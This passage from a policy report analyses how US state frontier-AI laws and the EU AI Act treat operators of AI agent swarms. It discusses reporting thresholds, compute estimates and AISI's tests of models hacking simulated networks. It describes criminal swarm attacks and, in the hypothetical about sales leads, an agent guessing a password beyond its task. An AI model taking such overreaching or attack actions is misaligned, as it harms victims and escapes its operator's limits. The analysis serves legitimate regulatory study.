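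The committee also wrote a new analysis for the September hearing, again titled *SB 53* (2025). It attributes the changes as a group to "opposition concerns" and mentions that the sponsors had narrowed various definitions, but it gives no reason for extending the autonomy condition to cyberattacks or for dropping "scheme, or course of conduct". It reprints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, whose printed complaints concern other things, such as the revenue threshold, trade secrets and the size of the fines.

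The closest thing to a rationale comes from a group of experts whom Newsom appointed after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. They recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. The committee applied this to crime. People have long used technology to commit crimes, but the committee argued that frontier models can work "with minimal or no human prompting" and so could commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies could not.

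That is a sensible reason to have some kind of autonomy condition, but it can't explain why the wording became stricter, because the committee made the same argument in July, when the part on cyberattacks had no such condition.

The argument also doesn't apply well to swarms. Even when an operator supervises 400 agents well, AI adds a danger because the operator doesn't need human accomplices.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* assesses the earlier bill of that name against the danger of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". By July 2025 New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), harms covered by that version had to involve either weapons or "autonomous conduct". California's drafters may have borrowed the idea from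 New York, though this is a guess.

### New York and Illinois

New York soon adopted California's wording, which may have come from New York in the first place. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's entire text with California's or to veto it. She and the sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that uses much of California's text. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

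The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same autonomy condition as SB 53, word for word, along with the same "single incident" requirement and the same three routes. So does the final text of Illinois SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The 200,000 thefts would therefore raise the same questions in all three states.

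The differences are mostly about procedure:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Already in force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
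| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The shorter deadlines will make borderline cases harder to judge. A developer in New York or Illinois could have three days to decide whether a stranger's supervision of 400 agents was meaningful. It also can't wait until it is certain, because it must report once it has good grounds to believe an incident occurred.

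Both newer laws allow a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Only large frontier developers have to file that statement, so the fine almost certainly doesn't apply to their customers, even though someone running a swarm could be said to operate a model.

New York has the most room to adjust because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could explain what counts as meaningful supervision. It might also ask developers to report large crimes that customers commit while closely supervising the AI, though a developer could challenge that as going beyond the statute.

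California's yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so changing the autonomy condition would take a new bill.

Illinois' sponsors don't seem to have explained the condition either. At the signing in July 2026, state senator Mary Edly-Allen said that Illinois was unwilling to wait for Congress (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, is mostly about audits, incident reports and whistleblowers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a phrase that California added in a few weeks, with little explanation, is now close to a national standard.

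### How much does the exclusion matter?

Supporters can point out that legislators did not write these laws to catch thieves. All three leave duties and remedies under other laws in place, and the operator in the example has committed 200,000 thefts regardless of how a court interprets "meaningful".

The laws don't make developers pay for the harm, either. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, ended one of his messages announcing amendments to the bill with the words "No liability". New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person is responsible, and an operator who ordered the thefts would be the obvious person to name.

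This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the laws let criminals go free, but a weaker one to the complaint that the state may not find out in time. People who each lose $6,000 in different cities will go to different police forces, and each force will see some modest frauds. The developer may be the first to notice that one account, or one group of accounts, is behind all of them, but these laws don't require it to tell anybody if the operator supervises the agents well.

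A second reply is that developers already plan for misuse by people. The committee's July analysis quotes a Google threshold for models that can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and make such attacks at least ten times cheaper. It also quotes an OpenAI warning about models that help novices create biological threats. Both concern help given to a human, and neither requires the model to act alone. Senator Wiener's office says SB 53 turns such voluntary commitments into law, and a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

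SB 53 may not hold developers to their promises about human-directed crime. It defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that broke a promise to block criminal customers could argue that the promise concerned supervised attacks and was never legally part of the framework, even though it appeared in the same document. The July draft required developers to describe how they test for misuse. The enacted list of ten topics doesn't mention misuse, although the committee still assumed in its September analysis that frameworks would cover it. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

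The size threshold probably excludes more incidents than the autonomy condition does. The published accounts of GTG-1002, GTG-50029 and the hacker on Cairn describe serious break-ins, but they don't report 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic chose to publish what it knew about the first two. If California removed only the autonomy condition, a developer that discovered a similar operation could probably still keep it secret without breaking SB 53.

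## Do compute and capability thresholds register a swarm?

The California, New York and Illinois laws set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a legal trigger based on how much computing a developer used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Running a thousand copies of a model doesn't change how much computing was used to train it, so these thresholds can cover the model inside a swarm but can't register the swarm itself.

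### Why laws count training operations

Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Training compute is also convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it is a single number, and few companies can afford to get near the threshold. Dangerous abilities are harder to measure because somebody has to build tests and run them on a finished model.

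Other measures of size have similar advantages. SB 53 also uses a revenue test, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. All of these measures describe the developer or the model, but not how many copies are running, for how long, or for whom.

### How much computing does a swarm use?

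Suppose one operator runs 1,000 agents continuously for 30 days, and each agent writes 50 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The model uses 200 billion numbers, called active parameters, to produce each token, and performs about two operations with each number.

- **Tokens written:** 1,000 agents × 50 tokens × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^11
- **Operations per token:** 2 × 200 billion = 4 × 10^11
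- **Total operations:** about 5 × 10^22

That is about 1/2,000 of 10^26 and 1/190 of the EU's figure. The operator would need about 1.9 million agents to reach 10^26 operations in a month, or almost 160 years with 1,000 agents.

The calculation counts only the text that agents write, although they also read web pages, files and one another's messages. If they processed ten tokens for each one they wrote, using the same number of operations per token, the total would rise to about 6 × 10^23, still less than a hundredth of 10^26. The calculation also ignores the extra operations needed to handle long documents and the time agents spend waiting for tools. It assumes a model size, but a model five times larger would use five times as many operations, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

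On the same assumptions, 10,000 agents running for 88 hours, about the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, would use around 6 × 10^22 operations. The hacker on Cairn probably used far less. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the hacker's $5,000 would buy 500 million tokens. Under these assumptions, those tokens would take 2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

Even a swarm that used 10^26 operations wouldn't meet the legal test, because the laws count operations used to train a model, not to run it.

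### Can running compute make up for less training?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that using more computing power to run models could undermine these thresholds. A model trained below the legal limit might match one above it if given longer to work. Developers could also use such a model to generate good training data for its successor, making that model more capable without a much larger training run.

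*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the first argument against published benchmark scores. Using more compute to run a model raised its scores, but with diminishing returns, and the scores eventually stopped rising. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every level of running compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the scores that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300.

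Ruiloba Portilla describes that gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Either way, cutting training compute tenfold makes a model expensive to run if it answers millions of questions, though the added expense may be small for a criminal who needs to get into one company.

The post comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, so it defends a measure that its host's proposal depends on. It accepts, though, that the evidence on Ord's second argument is harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data, which makes the models cheaper to run. For one broad set of benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year.

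These data concern how much text a model produces to answer benchmark questions. A swarm instead uses running compute to work on many things at once, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### What developers' own thresholds measure

Developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. Some cover the help a model gives people, such as Google's threshold for making cyberattacks cheaper, which California's legislators quoted. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

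Other thresholds concern what a model can do by itself. In the same update, Anthropic listed the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI set out two ways a model can reach "Critical", its highest level for hacking. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

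The second route describes a swarm operator's position quite well, since somebody has to supply the goal. Both routes also measure what the model can do, regardless of whether a particular customer watches it closely. SB 53's autonomy condition, by contrast, makes a company's duty to report a cyberattack depend on that supervision.

Reaching a capability threshold has serious consequences, at least on paper. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also sufficiently reduce them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still used the Critical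 level to rate its newest models in November.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy tied each capability level to particular safeguards and promised a pause if Anthropic couldn't put them in place. The version that took effect in February 2026 introduced reports that estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models together. Such a report could account for swarms, because the total risk depends partly on how many copies customers run and what they do with them.

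### One agent or many, and with what budget?

OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold describes what "a model" can do without specifying a number of agents or a spending limit. Whether a model reaches the threshold can therefore depend on how many agents and how much spending the testers allow. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as "best-of-N", in which a model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best one. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

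The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since measured the effect of the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimate from roughly two hours to fourteen.

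Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. The extra budget helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and didn't help at all on a healthcare benchmark. AISI and the security company Irregular had earlier found that recent models make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets evaluators usually allow.

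A swarm operator can easily exceed these budgets. Each of the 1,000 agents in the arithmetic above writes about 130 million tokens in a month, not counting what it reads.

An operator can use extra tokens for one long attempt or for several shorter ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten would have about a 97% chance. An attacker's real chances are probably lower, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places and a failed attempt can alert the victim. Still, someone who runs ten copies can succeed fairly reliably with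 a model that looks unreliable in a test.

### Do agents work better as a team?

Separate attempts need no teamwork. When agents have to cooperate, adding more of them can make the result worse.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. Every setup had the same tools and total compute, so a team couldn't do better just by using more compute. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, teams with a lead agent did up to 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

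Agents in a team have to summarise what they know in messages, which loses detail and uses up part of the budget. Errors also spread, growing by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents whose work nobody checked, compared with 4.4 when a lead agent checked the work first. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

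*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose as agents were added, then fell after a peak. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team quadrupled it. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of teams built on Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model, fell by 27.45% as they grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that efficiency doesn't change linearly with team size, and identified a limited range in which teams without a set structure work efficiently.

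Better organisation can raise the team size at which performance peaks. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) tested a system that detects clashes between coding agents as they write, instead of when they combine their finished work. Scores kept improving as the maximum team size rose from two to eight. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

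Results from eight agents may not hold for 500, and a criminal may not care about efficiency, particularly when somebody else pays for the tokens. But the pattern fits the known attacks. Breaking into 100 online shops is 100 separate jobs, so the agents have little need to communicate. Getting deep into one well-defended network is more like the planning task, because each step depends on the access gained in the one before. Adding agents should therefore increase the number of victims more reliably than it helps attackers breach harder targets.

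The Navier–Stokes result suggests that a very large swarm can also go deeper into one problem. But OpenAI's staff had to carry ideas between groups of agents, and it isn't clear what a tenth as many agents would have achieved.

### The UK test of GPT-6.2 Astra

On December 1 AISI published a test that shows how far a model can now get against a fairly difficult target without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the target, Zero Energy, which is AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. Testers had planted weaknesses in earlier networks for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

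| Model | Completed runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

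The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

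The lack of internet access made the test harder for the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra against a real company and expect the same success.

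The price may matter more to an operator than the perfect score. At the median cost, attacking 100 networks of this kind would take about $17,000, and the attacks could run at the same time because none depends on the others. Live defenders would stop some of them, but the operator doesn't need all 100 to succeed.

The result also gives some support to capability thresholds. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI agrees with the rating. The company released the model with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. If those safeguards work, they hinder a person running 1,000 agents as much as a person running one, and nobody needs to count the agents. If they fail, OpenAI's framework has no higher level for the person running 1,000.

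### What else could a threshold count?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss risks that arise from how people deploy agents. A legislature that agreed could instead measure spending, the size of the organisation or the compute used to run agents.

The compute used to run agents is the most direct measure of a swarm, and providers can already see much of it because they bill customers for tokens. But total compute alone doesn't distinguish one person running 1,000 agents from a company whose 1,000 employees each run one. Operators can also split their work across accounts, as the propagandist in Bangladesh did. A limit low enough to catch the hacker on Cairn would also cover every customer who spends $5,000.

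A spending test has a similar weakness. Three operations from the past year and a half show what a limit of, say, $1 million would do:

| Operation | What the operator spent on AI | What happened | Over $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm | Several million dollars | A mathematical proof | Yes |
| The hacker on Cairn | About $5,000 | Break-ins at more than 100 companies' sites | No |
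| GTG-50029 | Nothing, because the keys were stolen | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations | No |

The limit would apply to the mathematicians but to neither hacker, because harder work costs more and much of the crime so far has been easy. A high limit might still be useful against a well-funded group attempting something much larger.

Entity-based regulation imposes duties on an organisation based on its size or overall AI activity, regardless of which model is involved. SB 53's revenue test already does this in part. A purely entity-based rule could require a large provider to look for criminal swarms on all its models, including those trained below 10^26 operations. But it would reach a lone operator only through the provider, so it wouldn't help with downloaded models.

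Training compute looks better when compared with each of these alternatives. Its defenders can say it was only ever meant as a cheap first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve expensive testing. Ruiloba Portilla's results support that use, since models with more training did better at every budget for running them. The most capable swarms will therefore tend to run on models from developers who already have legal duties.

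The defence is weaker for swarms that don't need the most capable model. The hacker on Cairn appeared to use DeepSeek's models for part of the work, and the agents got into fewer than a tenth of the sites they tried. If running costs keep falling, an operator with a mediocre model can afford to try many more sites.

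## What does the EU AI Act require of the person running the agents?

The EU AI Act imposes duties on people who use AI systems as well as on companies that build them, so it comes closer than the three American laws to regulating someone who runs a swarm. The operator's duties depend mostly on what the agents are used for. Someone who uses them to choose between job applicants will have many duties starting in December 2027, while someone who uses them to break into online shops has almost none under this law, now or later.

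A hypothetical freelancer rents access to a commercial model, sets up 300 agents and uses them to screen job applications for client companies in the EU. A lead agent assigns the applications to the others, which score them, and each client receives a shortlist. The freelancer also uses the same agents for a private project, tracing ancestors through old newspapers and online archives.

### Do agents count as AI systems?

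The Act became law in 2024, before agents were in wide use, and it doesn't define them. Bertuzzi's *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how the Act would regulate agents. According to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, the Commission's initial views left people asking whether an agent always qualifies as an AI system.

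The European Commission's published guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, says the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", because an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface. The Commission still calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The freelancer's swarm easily fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

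The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked agents, however many there are, as one system when they work together towards a purpose the Act regulates, so the freelancer answers for one system instead of 300. An operator also cannot avoid the Act's requirements by having each agent extract one detail from an application and then claiming that none of them is screening anybody.

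The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but added no special duties for agents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

### Why is hiring high-risk when hacking isn't?

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety parts of them. The rest have an intended purpose that appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The listed employment uses include recruitment.

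The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Scoring applicants on their skills and work history is almost certainly profiling, so the freelancer can't rely on the exemption.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the freelancer's supervision can't by itself remove the high-risk label either, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a hiring tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Unlike California's SB 53, the European high-risk rules have no autonomy condition.

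The high-risk rules also miss many swarms because none of the eight areas in Annex III covers breaking into computers, stealing data or running a romance scam. The swarm run by the hacker on Cairn wouldn't have been a high-risk system even if the hacker had worked from Paris. The swarm run by the propagandist in Bangladesh comes closer, because Annex III includes systems intended to influence elections.

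Classifying systems by purpose also works badly for general-purpose agents. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. That works for software sold to sort CVs, but a general-purpose agent will sort CVs, book flights or write code depending on what somebody types. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that becomes a different case once somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

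A lead agent might make that change itself. If it were told to "prepare Monday's hiring meeting", it could decide that a ranking would be useful and assign 50 agents to produce one. Under the Act, the provider is supposed to assess the system's purpose before it goes into service, which is hard to do if the agents choose some of their own tasks.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission looks at everything a provider publishes to decide whether a system is high-risk. A system presented as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising encourages them. This is a sensible way to stop companies from disclaiming uses they promote. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk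 Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

### Provider, deployer or neither?

A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes starting to use it oneself. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. One person can be both, and the freelancer's role depends on how the swarm came together:

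| What the freelancer does | Provider? | Deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a hiring swarm on a rented model and runs it for clients | Yes | Yes |
| Builds the swarm and lets clients run it | Yes | No, the clients are |
| Screens applicants with a ready-made agent product whose maker clearly rules out hiring | Yes | Yes |
| Screens applicants with a ready-made agent product that its maker advertises for any task | Probably not, the maker is | Yes |
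| Runs a self-built swarm on family history | Possibly | No |

A person can be the provider of a high-risk system without having trained a model, because the rented model is only a component of that system. The freelancer wrote the instructions, connected the tools and set up the lead agent, and that work turned a general model into a system for judging job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces the Act's rules on when the deployer of a ready-made product becomes its provider. This happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a freelancer who uses a product for hiring against its maker's clear instructions has changed its purpose and becomes its provider.

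The same freelancer may avoid taking on the provider's duties by choosing a product that its maker advertises for every task. If the Commission's draft is right, that product is already high-risk, so using it for hiring doesn't change its classification, and the maker keeps those duties. Two freelancers doing identical work could therefore have very different obligations, depending on how the makers of their products advertise them.

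The law firm DLA Piper (2026) assumes the opposite, that the user decides what a general-purpose tool is for and so may take on a provider's duties. The Commission's reading is closer to the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. But DLA Piper's approach puts responsibility on the person who chose to screen applicants. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described the Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25 as still in development.

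AI companies have a good reason to prohibit the use of their systems for hiring. Under the European Union's July amendments, the original provider must normally give a new provider technical documents, details of known failures and access for testing. It doesn't have to do so if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A freelancer who ignores such a warning therefore takes on a provider's duties without a right to that help.

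### The exclusion for private use

The freelancer isn't a deployer when using agents for personal projects in the evenings. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes anyone using AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The exclusion sets no limit on the number of agents, the amount of money or the number of strangers affected, so tracing one's ancestors with 300 agents is still a personal activity.

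The definition of a provider has no matching exception, so a hobbyist who builds a swarm for private use might technically be its provider. This could matter if the agents emailed possible cousins, because providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue that case.

Someone who steals for a living would struggle to claim the exclusion for personal, non-professional activity. The activist behind GTG-50029 has a better argument if nobody paid for the attacks, although building a public search engine of other people's political connections is hard to describe as personal. Even if the activist is a deployer, the main deployer duties wouldn't apply, because they cover only high-risk systems and a hacking swarm isn't one.

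### What the freelancer would have to do

As a provider, the freelancer would have to manage the hiring system's risks, test its accuracy, keep technical documents, check that it complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. Small businesses can use simplified paperwork, but these duties are still a lot of work for one person.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't limit the number of agents per person or specify what share of the results somebody must read.

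Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the right competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about job applicants, the deployer must tell them. EU data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions.

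These two articles are written for a provider and a deployer who can check each other. The provider writes the instructions and builds the stop control, and the deployer uses them and reports problems back. The freelancer does both jobs, so no second person uses the instructions or receives the reports. This makes an outside regulator more important, because nobody else has a duty to check the freelancer's work.

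Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the deployer's duties are too light. The only duties they identify that address the quality of an agent's work are monitoring and record-keeping, although deployers choose the agent's tools and permissions and may have the most control over it. They also think the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems designed to work mostly without people. The criticism is weaker where the operator built the swarm, because that operator also has the provider's heavier duties.

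The Act's roles don't change as agents become more autonomous. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief about compensation for harm, argues that responsibility should move from users to developers as users lose control. It cites British law on self-driving cars, which makes the company responsible for how the car drives itself. The comparison fits a swarm operator less well because the freelancer, unlike a passenger, can change how the system works, including how often the agents stop for approval. Removing every checkpoint shouldn't free the freelancer from responsibility.

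### Bans that apply at any level of autonomy

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices regardless of how autonomous the system is or how closely a person supervises it. For agents, the European Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Chinese dating-app studio in Anthropic's collection might have broken these bans if it had operated in Europe, though a regulator would have to show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The freelancer's agents would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces if they scored applicants' emotions in video interviews.

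Two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The Act bans the use of these systems only when "the deployer" uses them to create such material. A private individual isn't a deployer, so the ban on use probably doesn't apply to them. Criminal law can still apply, and the company that supplied the tool may have broken the Act.

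None of the bans covers hacking or theft as such. The Act leaves those to criminal law.

### What applies in December 2026

The freelancer has few duties so far, because the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months:

| Part of the Act | What it means for the freelancer | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, Article 5 | No harmful manipulation or other banned uses | In force since February 2025, with two bans added on December 2, 2026 |
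| AI literacy, Article 4 | Support the training of any staff who work with the agents | In force |
| Transparency, Article 50 | Make sure applicants know when they are talking to an AI | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules, including Articles 14, 25 and 26 | All the provider and deployer duties for hiring systems | Postponed from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 |

A freelancer who works alone has no staff to train, and the transparency rule adds little if the agents only read applications and never contact the applicants. The freelancer can therefore screen thousands of people today without any duty under the Act to oversee the agents, keep logs or tell the applicants about them.

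The European Union delayed the start date because the technical standards weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the arrival of the standards, as CERRE explains, but legislators preferred fixed dates.

A high-risk system already in service before December 2, 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. A freelancer who starts now and changes nothing could therefore continue without complying. This exemption probably won't last, because AI companies replace their models often and moving 300 agents to a new one may count as a significant change.

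### Who would enforce it?

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for building its rules around particular models or systems, for spreading responsibility over many parties, and for relying on institutions that check only from time to time and often lack expertise and money.

The objection to rules about particular systems is partly out of date for hiring, since the Commission's draft treats linked agents as a single system. It remains strong for hacking, where the Act's specific defences against misuse are mainly duties on the companies behind the most capable models, such as those above the 10^25 threshold. A voluntary code of practice tells these companies how to comply. Those that follow it must assess four risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and test their models with the kinds of tools that agents use. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the code covers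 misuse by people, so the assessment should still cover attacks that a hacker closely supervises. But they warn that misuse is deliberate and hard to detect, and that even a careful assessment may not reveal how somebody will later use a model.

Responsibility is less scattered when one person builds and runs the swarm, but information is still split between the model's developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the freelancer, who knows what the agents are doing. The Act requires developers to help those who build on their models understand them, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer could offer only vague caveats and that its customers have few ways under the Act to demand more.

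Enforcement is also split between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Under the European Union's amendments, the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise the freelancer. If a national authority suspects that the fault lies in a large company's agent product, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A hiring swarm could reject many people in that time. The AI Office can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose fines.

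Fines may not worry the freelancer much. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover for breaking the high-risk rules, and small businesses face whichever is lower. A freelancer with a turnover of €80,000 would risk at most €2,400. An order to stop using the system would be more serious, but an authority has to find the system first. Registration should help it find operators who comply, but it probably has a greater need to find those who don't.

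### Is the gap in scope, timing or enforcement?

For the hiring freelancer, the Act's main gap is timing. It covers the freelancer and requires human oversight, and being in charge of the agents doesn't exempt anyone. But these rules don't apply until December 2027, and they could still prove inadequate if national authorities aren't ready by then.

Most other swarms fall outside the scope of these rules, and waiting won't change that. For deliberate criminals, this gap matters less than it first appears. People who already ignore the law against theft won't keep logs for six months because Article 26 requires it, so adding hacking to Annex III would achieve little.

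More importantly, the Act omits the careless operator with a lawful purpose. Suppose the freelancer switches the 300 agents from recruitment to finding sales leads for clients. The agents search websites, collect contact details and send messages, and one of them guesses a password to reach a better list. Finding sales leads isn't in Annex III, so even after 2027 the Act won't require the freelancer to watch the agents or have a way to stop them.

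## When does a human in charge count as real oversight?

The AI Act's high-risk rules are on hold, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already restricts what the freelancer's 300 hiring agents can decide. It limits certain decisions made without human involvement. New York City's rules on hiring software also depend on how much a human decides. Both give organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, whether or not that person does anything useful.

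European regulators have concluded that human oversight is real only if the reviewer can change the result and looks at the evidence behind it. One person can probably do that for about a dozen busy agents, but not for 1,000.

### What does "solely" mean in the GDPR?

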